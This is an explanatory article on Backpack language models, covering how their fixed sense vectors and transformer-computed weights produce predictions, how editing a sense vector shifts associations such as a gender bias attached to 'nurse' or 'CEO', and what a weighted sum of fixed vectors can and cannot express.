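# Backpack language models and their sense vectors

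## Word vectors, transformers and the difficulty of changing what a model associates with one word

A Backpack is a type of language model, introduced in 2023, whose design lets a person change what the model associates with a single word. The change acts in the same direction wherever the word appears. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which it is hard to change a single word's associations in this way. Word2vec, a method from 2013, made such changes easy but predicted text poorly. The Backpack's design draws on both.

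### Predicting the next token

Language models read text in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. Common English words are mostly single tokens, but words in other languages are split more often. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, including three for *Trägheit* ("inertia"). The first Backpacks, which Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) described in *Backpack Language Models*, use the tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A Backpack's editable vectors belong to tokens, so a word split into several tokens has no vectors of its own. In the English examples below, a token can be thought of as a word.

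Each token has an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that the model learns in training and uses as its first representation of the token. In the smallest GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers. To predict the token after "So long and thanks for", a model processes the embeddings of those five tokens and produces another vector, its final state. For each token in the vocabulary, it then multiplies the final state by the token's embedding, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is that token's logit, its raw score as a candidate for the next token.

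The logits and probabilities in this table come from Jurafsky and Martin, who pretend that the vocabulary has only four words. The two-number embeddings are made up to fit a final state of (1.0, 0.5).

| Possible next token | Embedding | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | (1.0, 0.4) | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
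| that | (−0.3, −0.4) | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

Logits can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, here 7.49.

Softmax makes the odds between two words depend only on the difference between their logits. Adding 0.5 to the logit of "the" multiplies its odds against "all" by e^0.5, about 1.65, regardless of the other words. "The" now has a probability of 0.45, against 0.37 for "all". Because a logit is a sum of products, adding a given vector to the final state changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, whatever the final state contained before. A model whose logits depend on its final representation in this way is called log-linear. Transformers are also log-linear in this last step, but the way they compute the final state makes it difficult to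 change what they associate with one word.

Training runs the model on real text and adjusts its numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the textbook example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, so the loss is 0.82 if "all" comes next, compared with about 2.5 if "that" does. Perplexity, the usual measure for language models, is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. With "all" in place, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the average loss over these two tokens is 0.54 and the perplexity is 1.72. A model that always divided its probability evenly among four tokens would have a perplexity of 4, so perplexity can be read loosely as the number of tokens the model is choosing between. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity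 depends on how many tokens a text has, which makes it hard to compare two models that split text into tokens differently.

### One vector per word

Word2vec came out of Google. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, wanted to learn word vectors from far more text than earlier neural networks could get through. Most of the cost of those networks sat in a non-linear hidden layer, so they took the layer out. What remains they called the continuous bag-of-words model, or CBOW. It takes the four words before a gap and the four words after it, averages their vectors, and guesses the missing word from the average:

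average = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈) / 8

logit of word w = average · u(w)

The v's are the fixed vectors of the eight neighbours, u(w) is a second vector that each word has for when it is a possible answer, and the dot is the multiply-and-add operation from the table above. The original used a faster variant of softmax for the last step, but the idea is the same. Training adjusts the vectors until the right words get good scores.

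Learning to predict missing words can capture something about meaning because words that appear in similar contexts tend to mean similar things. This idea dates back to the 1950s and is called the distributional hypothesis. For example, people write both "a difficult decision" and "a hard decision", and both "difficult to make it up the steep hill" and "hard to climb the steep hill". A model that has to predict the missing word in such phrases benefits from giving "difficult" and "hard" similar vectors.

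Word vectors capture relations between words as well as similarity. Earlier work had found that the vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", lands nearest to "Queen". Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 19,544 such questions, on relations such as capitals, currencies, plurals and past tenses, and counted an answer as correct only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. With vectors of 1,000 numbers and six billion words of news text, CBOW got 63.7% right. Skip-gram, which predicts the neighbours from the word rather than the reverse, got 65.6%. The arithmetic correctly gives "Rome" for "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy", but it also makes errors, such as giving "plutonium" as the chemical symbol for uranium. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the search for the nearest word leaves out the words in the question. Still, the vectors contain a good deal of regular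 structure, including gender (brother is to sister as grandson is to granddaughter), so a fixed vector can carry a difference like the one between "he" and "she".

The method cannot account for word order, because an average is the same whatever order the words come in. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" therefore come out identical. Every word in the window also has a weight of one eighth, whether it is "not" or "the". In a second paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) called indifference to word order an inherent limitation of word representations, along with the inability to represent idioms. For example, one cannot easily combine "Air" and "Canada" to get an airline. They dealt with idioms by finding such phrases in the text and learning a vector for each whole phrase, but there is no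 similar fix for word order.

Ignoring word order hurts skip-gram's accuracy on a test of 1,040 sentences, each with one word missing and five words to choose from. Skip-gram alone got 48.0% of them right. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads words in sequence and so registers their order, got 55.4%. Combining the two raised the score to 58.9%, so the vectors evidently held information that the recurrent networks had missed.

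An advantage of CBOW is that editing a word's vector has a predictable effect. Suppose someone finds that the word "CEO" raises the logit of "he" as the missing word, and subtracts the part of its vector responsible. In every window where "CEO" occurs once, the average moves by exactly one eighth of the change. The logit of "he" therefore falls by the same amount in every such window, and the person making the edit doesn't need to know anything about the sentences.

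### What a transformer does with the words

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. It beat the best earlier results in English-to-German translation by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard score for translations. The transformer has since become the standard architecture for language models.

An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates why context matters with two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road, in one because "it was too tired" and in the other because "it was too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but word2vec has a single vector for both. A transformer also starts from a fixed embedding, but then recomputes the vector at each position from its context.

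To the embedding of each token the model adds a vector for its position, which is one simple way for word order to get in. Then the vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step computes a weighted sum over the current position and all earlier ones:

output at position i = sum over j ≤ i of α(i,j) · value(j)

Here value(j) is a vector computed from the current vector at position j, and the weights α(i,j) are positive and sum to one. The model computes a "query" vector from position i and a "key" vector from each position j, takes their dot products, scales them down and applies softmax to get the weights. When i is the position of "it" in the chicken sentence, "chicken" and "road" would probably get large weights. Positions after i get no weight, because the model has to predict those tokens and could otherwise copy them. Each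 block computes several such sums in parallel (eight in the original transformer), with separate queries, keys and values, so that different sums can capture different relations between words.

The attention step resembles word2vec's average with better-chosen weights, but the feed-forward step does more than average. It passes the vector at each position separately through a small two-layer network, which in the original design replaces every negative intermediate value with zero. The block adds the results of both steps to its input vector and passes the total on. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks, and large models have 96 or more.

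Replacing negative values with zero is enough to make the effect of one word depend on the others. Suppose one of the thousands of units in a block's feed-forward network receives 2 from the word "CEO" and some other amount from the rest of the sentence, and an edit reduces the contribution of "CEO" to 1. If the rest of the sentence contributes 3, the unit's output drops from 5 to 4. If the rest contributes −3, the output is zero both before and after the edit, so the edit has no effect on that unit.

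Stacking transformer blocks compounds the problem. From the second block on, the vectors in the weighted sum are already mixtures of several words, and so are the queries and keys that set the weights. Editing one word's embedding therefore changes both the vectors the model adds up and the weights it gives to other words' vectors. The final state depends on the whole text, and there is no general way to separate the part that came from "CEO" from the part that came from "believes".

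### "The CEO believes that"

Hewitt and colleagues open their paper with the example "The CEO believes that", which a language model trained on ordinary text is more likely to continue with "he" than "she". A model can learn this preference without anyone intending it. Jurafsky and Martin give "The professor said that he" as an example of a sentence from which, after enough repetitions, a model could learn to associate professors only with men. When Hewitt and colleagues replace "CEO" with "nurse", the model prefers "she" instead. The preference for "he" therefore seems to come from the word "CEO", and a proper correction should work in every sentence that contains it.

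That correction is hard to make in a transformer. The obvious place to edit is the embedding of "CEO", the only thing about the word that stays the same from sentence to sentence. But the embedding affects the prediction only through all the blocks, so a change that weakens "he" after "The CEO believes that" may have little effect, or a different one, in a longer sentence about a CEO and a car. Most transformers also use the same embedding table to compute their logits, so the edit changes how readily the model writes "CEO". Hewitt and colleagues tried an edit of this kind on a transformer, and it barely reduced the bias. The vectors at the position of "CEO" in later blocks exist only for the current sentence. The parameters of the blocks stay the same across sentences, but the model uses them for every word in the vocabulary. Lowering the final logit of "he" would reliably make the word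 less likely, but it would do so in every sentence, including those about someone's grandfather, where "he" is correct.

Transformers can be edited, and Hewitt and colleagues cite the sizeable literature on doing so, some of which covers changing single facts. Their objection is that almost any intervention on a transformer has effects that depend on the context in complicated ways, so a person who has checked an edit in a hundred sentences still has no guarantee about the next one. They want a non-contextual change, made to the word alone, with predictable effects in all contexts. The nurse swap is an intuition more than a proof. It shows that the word matters in that sentence, but not whether the tendency to predict "he" comes from one removable piece. A model's design can encourage this, but one still has to check.

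Hewitt and colleagues, at Stanford University, proposed the Backpack to combine the editable vectors of word2vec with the predictive power of a transformer. Each word has several fixed vectors, and a transformer sets only their weights. The prediction comes from the weighted sum, so changing one of the vectors of "CEO" shifts the relative probability of "he" and "she" in the same direction in every sentence containing the word, though more strongly in some than in others.

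## How a Backpack computes a prediction

Hewitt and colleagues call a Backpack's fixed vectors sense vectors. Their main English model has 16 of them for every token, each a list of 768 numbers. To predict what follows the four tokens of "The nurse said that", the model multiplies each of 64 sense vectors by its own weight and adds up the results. The name "Backpack" is a play on "bag of words", a collection of words whose order doesn't matter. A Backpack is like a bag but more orderly, because word order affects the weights.

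One network makes the sense vectors and a separate one makes the weights.

### From one embedding to 16 sense vectors

Both networks start from the same embedding table, E, which holds 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens. If x is a token, Ex is its embedding. The sense network, FF, turns that embedding into all of the token's sense vectors at once:

C(x) = FF(Ex)

The sense index ℓ runs from 0 to 15 and picks out one of the 16 vectors, so C(nurse, 10) is sense 10 of "nurse".

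FF is a feed-forward network much like the ones inside a transformer. It first rescales the embedding so that its numbers have a standard average and spread, a step known as layer normalisation. A two-layer network then widens the 768 numbers to 3,072, narrows them back to 768 and adds the result to its input. Another two-layer network widens them to 3,072 again and then to 12,288, which the model cuts into 16 vectors of 768. (Hewitt and colleagues mention that one of the normalisations and one of the additions got in by accident, from the code they were building on.)

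These layers are non-linear, but they take only one token's embedding as input, so "nurse" gives the same 16 vectors in every text. After training, one can compute these vectors once and look them up in a table.

Training such a table directly would mean learning 50,257 × 16 = 804,112 vectors. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) puts this at about 620 million parameters, five times as many as in the transformer that computes the weights. The shared network needs about 46 million, with about 38 million of them in its last matrix, which maps 3,072 numbers to 12,288.

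Because one network makes all the sense vectors, the same part of its last matrix produces sense 10 of "nurse", "CEO" and every other token. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is why a given sense index tends to play a similar role across many words.

Sharing also restricts where a person can edit the model. Changing FF changes all 804,112 sense vectors. Changing the embedding of "nurse" also has several effects, because E supplies the input to both the sense network and the weight network and turns the final sum into logits. The change would alter all 16 sense vectors of "nurse", the weights in any text that contains the word, and the logit for "nurse". The safe place to edit is the finished vector, after FF. One computes the 16 vectors of "nurse", changes one of them and keeps the changed copy. The 2024 work on model editing stores its changes separately so that they affect only the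 chosen vectors.

### Weights from a transformer

The weight network is a transformer of the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 blocks and 124 million parameters. It processes the text as an ordinary language model would and produces a vector at each position. An ordinary model would now turn the last of these vectors into logits. The Backpack instead sends them all through one more attention step, which has its own queries and keys for each sense:

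score(ℓ,i,j) = query(ℓ,i) · key(ℓ,j) / √48

α(ℓ,i,j) = exp(score(ℓ,i,j)) / (sum over m ≤ i of exp(score(ℓ,i,m)))

Here i is the position the model is predicting from, and j is the position of the current token or an earlier one. The query comes from the transformer's vector at i and the key from its vector at j. Each has 48 numbers (768 divided by 16 senses). The resulting sense weight, α(ℓ,i,j), is how much of sense ℓ of token j goes into the prediction. It multiplies a sense vector, whereas a normal attention weight multiplies a value vector.

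The second line is a softmax over positions, so each sense's weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Suppose the model has processed "The nurse said that". For sense 10, the weights might be 0.03 on "The", 0.90 on "nurse", 0.05 on "said" and 0.02 on "that" (invented numbers). The other 15 senses each have their own four weights that sum to one, so the weights across all 16 senses always add up to 16.

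For each sense index, the weights across all positions in the text sum to 1. If "nurse" gets a weight of 0.9 for sense index 10, the other three words share the remaining 0.1 at that index. The weights for one word's 16 senses have no fixed total, so "nurse" could get 0.9 for both sense 10 and sense 3, or almost nothing for all 16. When the text is only one token long, every weight is exactly 1, and the model's prediction comes from the plain sum of that token's 16 vectors.

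The published code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, computes the weights without using the sense vectors. Editing sense 10 of "nurse" therefore doesn't change any of the weights for a given text. If the model then writes more text, the edit may lead it to choose a different next word, which can change both the text and the weights from there on.

The weight network does not have to be a transformer. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network could also work, and the properties derived below would still hold as long as its weights were non-negative.

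### Why a sense vector always pushes the same way

With vectors and weights in hand, the model adds up and scores:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σℓ α(ℓ,i,j) C(xⱼ,ℓ)

probabilities for token i+1 = softmax(Eᵀoᵢ)

The sums run over all positions j up to i and all 16 senses. Eᵀoᵢ is shorthand for multiplying oᵢ with each token's embedding in turn, which gives 50,257 logits. This last step is linear, so it makes no difference whether the model adds the vectors first and then multiplies by the embeddings, or multiplies each vector first and then adds. Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, write out the second version:

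Eᵀoᵢ = Σⱼ Σℓ α(ℓ,i,j) EᵀC(xⱼ,ℓ)

The term EᵀC(x,ℓ) is the vocabulary projection of a sense, a list with one score for every token in the vocabulary. It depends only on the word and the sense index. The rest of the text enters only through α, a non-negative number that multiplies the whole list. Context can therefore increase a sense's contribution or shrink it almost to zero, but can't change its direction. If a sense of "nurse" scores "she" above "he", it favours "she" over "he" in every text. Sun and Hewitt call the list of scores the sense's meaning and the weight its importance. *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, Hewitt's doctoral thesis (2024), compares the vectors to knobs. The designers force the model to have knobs that work reliably, and training determines what each knob does.

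The size of the effect also has a limit, whereas no edit to a transformer's embeddings comes with such a bound. Because the weights for each sense index sum to one over the text, the weights on sense 10 of "nurse" total at most 1, however often the word occurs. If the projection scores "she" 2 points above "he", the sense adds between 0 and 2 points to that gap in any text.

The derivation requires every step between the sum and the logits to be linear. GPT-2 normalises its final state before computing logits, but the Backpack does not. Normalisation would divide the sum by its own spread, so removing one sense vector would rescale the contributions of all the others. Sun and Hewitt found Backpacks harder to train stably than transformers. They attribute this to the missing normalisation, because without it a batch of bad text can throw the sense vectors far off.

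The derivation also needs non-negative weights, but only for the part about direction. The original Backpack's weights are never negative, so a sense cannot raise a word in one context and lower it in another. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that computes each weight as the difference of two softmaxes, so weights can be negative. Each sense's contribution is still exactly its weight times its projection, so one can still read it off. But in the trained model, every sense had positive weights in some places and negative ones in others, with the negative share ranging from 26% to 61%. A sense that raises "she" in one sentence can lower it in the next, so deleting the sense would reduce a bias in the first and increase it in the second.

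Skianis and colleagues checked whether the equations hold in a trained model, the English Backpack that Hewitt and colleagues had released. They added up the contributions of all its senses and compared the total with the model's logits. The relative error was 4 in 10 million, about what rounding produces, and none of the weights was negative.

They also tested deletions, using smaller models trained on Wikipedia articles. At each of 300 places in the text, they found the ten contributions that most raised the logit of a target token. They then removed these one at a time and compared the change in the logit with the calculated contribution. For an ordinary Backpack, the two agreed to about one part in a million. When they inserted a small non-linear network between the sum and the logits, the calculated contributions were typically off by nearly half.

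Removing the ten contributions together from the ordinary Backpack cut the target token's probability by a factor of about 33 on average, while removing ten random ones had almost no effect. So a few terms can account for much of a prediction, even though the sum may have thousands.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the vocabulary consists of "she", "he" and "they", and one sense of "nurse" gives them scores of 2, 0 and 0. The other terms in the sum together contribute 0, 0.4 and 0.2. The sense has a weight of 0.9 in one sentence and 0.3 in another, where other words matter more. Deleting the sense means replacing its vector with zeros. The last column gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p(she)/p(he), which equals the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he".

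| Sense weight | Sense | Logits: she, he, they | p(she) | p(he) | p(they) | she/he log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | kept | 1.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | deleted | 0, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 | kept | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | deleted | 0, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −0.4 |

The deletion lowers the log-odds of "she" against "he" by exactly 1.8 in the first sentence and 0.6 in the second. Each drop is the sense's weight in that sentence times 2, the gap between "she" and "he" in the projection. The odds of "she" against "he" therefore fall by a factor of about 6 in the first sentence and about 1.8 in the second. The odds between "he" and "they" stay at 1.22 throughout, because the sense gives both words the same score.

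The guarantee covers logits and odds, but the change in probability depends on everything else in the sum. The same deletion lowers the probability of "she" by 42 percentage points in the first sentence and 13 in the second. If the first sentence also mentioned someone's grandfather, and the other terms gave "he" a logit of 6 instead of 0.4, the log-odds would still fall by exactly 1.8, but the probability of "she" would only fall from 1.5% to 0.2%.

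Deleting the vector also overshoots. Both sentences leaned towards "she" before, and now both lean towards "he", because the other terms favour "he" and the sense no longer outweighs them. One could shrink the vector instead. To make "she" and "he" equally likely, the sense has to contribute 0.4 to "she", which means keeping 22% of the vector in the first sentence and 67% in the second. No single fraction balances both sentences, so even in this small example, a fixed edit can reduce the bias in both but can't fully remove it from both.

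A real model is more complicated in two ways. First, if the weight of the sense on "nurse" drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the other 0.6 goes to the same sense index of other words, so the "other terms" would change from one sentence to the next. Second, a sense vector has a score for each of the 50,257 tokens, nearly all nonzero, so deleting it also removes any effect it had on words unrelated to gender. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a list of a sense's highest-scoring words shows only a small part of what the sense may do.

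### Word2vec and attention as special cases

Word2vec's CBOW model fits the Backpack equations with one sense vector per word and the same weight α for every word in the window. Hewitt shows in his thesis that CBOW becomes a simple language model if it averages only the vectors of the words before the one it predicts. A Backpack language model can therefore be read as that model with 16 vectors per word instead of one and weights that depend on the text.

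Deep averaging networks, a type of text classifier, also average word vectors, but Hewitt and colleagues note that they aren't Backpacks, because they then run the average through further non-linear layers. The model into which Skianis and colleagues inserted a non-linear network isn't a Backpack either, for the same reason.

A single attention layer is also a Backpack. Each of its parallel weighted sums comes from a separate head. Head ℓ multiplies the embedding of each token by two fixed matrices, V and O, and adds up the results:

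output at position i = Σⱼ Σℓ α(ℓ,i,j) O(ℓ)V(ℓ)Exⱼ

If the layer works directly on token embeddings, O(ℓ)V(ℓ)Ex depends only on the token, so it counts as sense ℓ of x. Such a layer also computes its attention weights directly from the embeddings, while a Backpack language model uses a 12-block transformer to compute them. Each attention head reduces a token's embedding to a smaller vector, with 64 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, before expanding it again. A Backpack's sense network has no such bottleneck.

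A whole transformer doesn't have this form, because of its feed-forward steps. Skianis and colleagues found that O(ℓ)V(ℓ)Ex vectors reproduced the output of one attention layer almost perfectly. When they tried to rebuild a transformer's final output from such vectors alone, the relative error was 0.85, so most of what the transformer computes is outside the Backpack form.

Generalized additive models, a family of models from statistics, look similar to Backpacks at first sight. They transform each input separately, add up the results and apply a final function Φ, which could be softmax:

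prediction = Φ(r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + … + rₙ(xₙ))

If a model's weights didn't depend on the text, "nurse" as the second word would add the same amount to the logit of "she" whatever the other words were. This is true of CBOW with a fixed window, whose weights never change. In a Backpack, the amount is a fixed score times a weight α, which depends on the whole text so far. Hewitt and colleagues expect that a model without such weights would be too limited to predict text well.

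### What the weights can hide

Each sense vector influences the prediction in a constant direction, but a word can also influence the prediction through the weight network. "Nurse" can change the weights of every sense vector at its own position and at later positions. It could, for instance, increase the weight of a sense of "said" that happens to favour "she". Deleting a sense of "nurse" would not remove this effect, which would be hard to find because the weight network is as opaque as any other transformer.

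The weights on the sense vectors appear to help determine whether a Backpack predicts a singular or plural verb, at least in some sentences. In *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, Sarah Chen and Tae Kyu Kim ran the English Backpack on pairs of sentences such as "the author laughs and smiles" and "the authors laugh and smile". When they gave the singular sentence the weights from the plural one but kept its own sense vectors, the model switched to the plural form of the second verb in all 20 pairs. The opposite swap produced a singular verb in 13 of 20. In other kinds of sentence, the swaps worked much less often, at most 7 times in 20.

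The weights of the two versions differed mainly on sense 5 of "the", which gives low scores to plural verbs such as "were" and "have". A large weight on this sense leads to a singular verb and a small one to a plural verb. "The" has the same vectors in both sentences, so the information about number was in the weight. Someone who wanted to change how the model treats "authors" and looked only at that word's vectors would probably have missed this. When Chen and Kim turned the subject's vectors up and down, the effect on the verb was very weak. The subject still seems to matter, since the swaps towards the singular often failed, but the model's general leaning towards plural verbs may explain some of those failures.

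In the nurse example, which looks more favourable, Chen and Kim calculated how much more each sense adds to the logit of "she" than to the logit of "he", the same quantity as in the worked example. For the text "The nurse came into the room. When", the largest differences came from the senses of "nurse", especially sense 10. The calculation takes the weights as given, so it can identify the vector that produces a preference for "she" but not the word that caused the weight network to use that vector.

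An association can also be spread over several words, or over several senses of one word that push in opposite directions. After Hewitt and colleagues deleted sense 10 from a set of profession nouns, the more likely of the two pronouns was on average 2.88 times as likely as the other, down from 4.34. Some of the remaining bias may come from other senses, other words or the weights. Some may also arise because the deletion overshot and made the other pronoun more likely, as in the worked example, since their measure counts a lean towards either pronoun.

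## What a weighted sum of fixed vectors can and cannot express

A Backpack's final state has to be a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the tokens in the text. A transformer's final state has no such constraint, so a transformer may be able to make predictions that a Backpack can't. Hewitt and colleagues ask whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers and answer "We don't know." Expressivity here means what a model could compute with the best possible parameters, whether or not training would find them. Their Backpacks predicted text about as well as the transformers inside them, so any limits can't be severe at that size, but the scores don't show what those limits are.

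### The basis argument

In a space of d dimensions, any d linearly independent vectors (none of them a combination of the others) form a basis, so weighted sums of them can produce every vector in the space. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if d of the sense vectors are linearly independent, a sufficiently complex weight network could combine them into any final state. In the main English model, d is 768. Only tokens in the text contribute sense vectors, 16 each, so forming a basis takes at least 48 tokens.

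A weighted sum of basis vectors can reach every point only if the weights can be any real numbers. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a basis of the plane, but reaching (−1, 2) requires weights of −1 and 2. A Backpack's weights are more restricted because they are never negative and sum to one for each sense index. Hewitt and colleagues don't work out how this affects the basis argument, but the derivation below follows from their equations in a few lines.

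Take a text of n tokens and a single sense index. Its contribution to the final state is a weighted average of n fixed vectors. With two tokens, the average lies somewhere on the line segment between two points, which has one dimension. With three tokens it lies in a triangle, and with n tokens in a shape of at most n − 1 dimensions, called the convex hull of the n vectors. The final state adds up one such average for each of the k sense indices, so

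dimension of the reachable set ≤ k(n − 1)

With k = 16, this gives 0 dimensions after one token, 16 after two and 48 after "The nurse said that". Reaching all 768 dimensions takes at least 49 tokens. A repeated token adds no new vectors, so n counts only the distinct tokens in the text.

Parts of this are known from work on attention. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, point out that softmax attention can't produce anything outside the convex hull of its value vectors. Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give a theorem for several attention heads in parallel, whose bound is the number of non-zero weights, kn. The bound above is smaller by k because each set of weights must sum to one.

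The bound also depends on the number of senses. Hewitt and colleagues trained models that use 640-dimensional vectors, with 1, 4, 16 and 64 senses per token. With one sense, such a model would need 641 different tokens to reach full dimension, but the texts in their main training runs were 512 tokens long. With 64 senses, it would need 11. Perplexity fell each time they added senses, but this is weak evidence that dimension was the problem, because the extra senses also added parameters.

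Even with enough tokens, the reachable set is bounded, unlike the set of linear combinations of a true basis. For any two candidate words, such as "she" and "he", each sense index adds to their log-odds an amount between the lowest and highest she/he score difference among the tokens present. If all those differences lie between −1 and 1, 16 senses can't push the log-odds beyond 16 in either direction, whatever the weights.

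The weights for each sense index must sum to 1, so a Backpack also cannot turn an index off by setting all its weights to zero, even when none of its vectors is useful. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary attention, where a head cannot easily output nothing. A Backpack could work around this by learning vectors that have little effect on the prediction, for instance by giving the comma a vector that scores all words about equally, or by weighting two vectors so that they cancel.

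One could also relax the constraints on the weights. *ZeroS* (2026) proves that attention weights that may be negative can reach strictly more outputs than softmax weights. In a Backpack, negative weights would remove the guarantee that a sense always pushes the output in the same direction, as happened in the variant by Skianis and colleagues. Dropping only the rule that weights sum to one would keep that guarantee and raise the bound to kn, but a single sense could then have an unlimited effect.

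### Why a small set can be enough

A model makes one prediction for each text, so the reachable set can leave out most of the space as long as it contains a good prediction for that text. The set also changes with the text. "The nurse said that" and "The recipe calls for" have different sets, and training can shape the sense vectors so that each set contains a sensible prediction. Having a fixed prediction after a single token does no harm either, because training can make the token's 16 vectors add up to a good one.

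A set of possible outputs with few dimensions can still include many combinations of sense vectors. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves that as softmax weights get sharper, the output of an attention head approaches one of the vectors it averages. In a Backpack, a single token would then supply the vector for each of the 16 sense indices. A text of four different tokens would allow 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, such combinations within a set of at most 48 dimensions.

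Transformers have a similar limit. The final state of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, so the odds between its tokens can vary in only 768 of 50,256 possible dimensions. In a 512-token text, about nine in ten predictions can draw on at least 49 tokens, though the share is somewhat lower if repeated tokens are counted once.

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, are less optimistic about converting an existing transformer, because they found that its final states spread over hundreds of dimensions. But they measured states from many texts, whereas the bound applies to one text at a time, and they say their finding is not a formal impossibility result.

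### Repeated tokens and contradictions

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single-layer transformer can't represent an additive model, in which every word adds its own fixed amount to a score. The proof uses a text that repeats one token. Attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which are all identical in such a text, so the output doesn't depend on how many tokens there are. Three copies of "great" give the same output as one, whereas an additive model would give three times the score.

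Leemann and colleagues leave position information out of their proof, but in a Backpack the conclusion holds even with it, because positions affect only the weights. A Backpack makes exactly the same prediction after a hundred copies of a token as after one, however deep its weight network is, so it can't learn that a run of some token usually stops after three. Adding a single different token removes this restriction. For example, if the text starts with a marker whose sense vectors are close to zero, the weight network can count the copies of "great" and shift weight from the marker to them as the count rises, up to a total of 1 per sense.

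Richter and Wattenhofer prove that no convex combination can represent "exclusive or", a function that is 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Suppose a Backpack with one sense per token should give "disagree" a score of 1 after "yes no" or "no yes", and 0 after "yes yes" or "no no". After "yes yes", the model mixes two copies of the same vector, so the result is that vector whatever the weights are. The "yes" vector must therefore give "disagree" a score of 0, and the same is true of the "no" vector. Any mixture of the two then also gives a score of 0.

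This works with two senses per token. Suppose the two senses of "yes" give "disagree" scores of 1 and −1, and both senses of "no" give it 0. The matching texts still give a total of 0. When the words differ, the weight network puts the first sense's weight on "yes", which adds 1, and the second sense's weight on "no", which adds 0, so the total is 1. Having several senses per word therefore lets the weight network take one sense from one word and a different sense from its neighbour, as well as adding storage.

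### Theorems about a single attention layer

A Backpack's final sum looks like one layer of attention, and there are several proofs that one layer isn't enough for certain tasks. Most of them don't carry over. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider prompts that list facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor" and then ask for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a layer with H heads, vectors of d numbers and p bits of precision fails on some such prompts if

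H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where n is the number of people. The proof splits each head's sum into a part from the sentences about mothers and a part from those about professions, and each part is computable without seeing the other. The second part is too small to hold all the professions. In a Backpack, the weights come from 12 transformer blocks that have already processed the whole prompt, so the sum doesn't split like this. The numbers are also generous. With 16 heads, 768 numbers per vector and 16 bits, the inequality holds only from about 14,300 people upwards, far more than would fit in a 512-token text.

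*Induction* is another such task. The model has to find the previous occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer has to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do this. Induction should still suit a Backpack well, because the weight network has enough layers to find the right place, and the token to copy is already in the text, along with its sense vectors. Some of these vectors raise the score of their own token. For example, the top-scoring token for sense 7 of "Messi" is "Messi" itself.

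Proofs about what the weight network can't compute are unlikely to come soon. According to *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026), even proving that two-layer transformers can't compute some key function seems far beyond current techniques. The limits one can establish for a Backpack come from its use of a weighted sum of fixed sense vectors.

### Negation

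Hewitt and colleagues report that they often hear a different objection, that a sum of vectors can't handle something like negation. The objection is fair for word2vec's CBOW, whose weights are fixed. If "not" raises the score of "cold" after "The soup is not hot, it is", it also raises it after "The soup is not cold, it is".

They reply that a weight network that detects the negation can redistribute the weights, as long as the words in the text supply the necessary sense vectors. Suppose one sense of "hot" raises "steaming" by 2 and another raises "cold" by 2 (invented numbers). After "The soup is hot, it is", the weights might be 0.8 and 0.1, which gives "steaming" 1.6 and "cold" 0.2. With "not" in the sentence, the weight network can swap the two weights without changing either vector, which gives "cold" 1.6 and "steaming" 0.2.

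Hewitt and colleagues don't test this on negation, but Chen and Kim describe a similar case in a trained model, where the weight on a sense of "the" helped decide whether the verb was singular or plural. The condition about building blocks matters more. "Cold" is so closely tied to "hot" that a sense of "hot" could easily raise its score, but for other questions, the word most closely tied to the answer isn't in the text.

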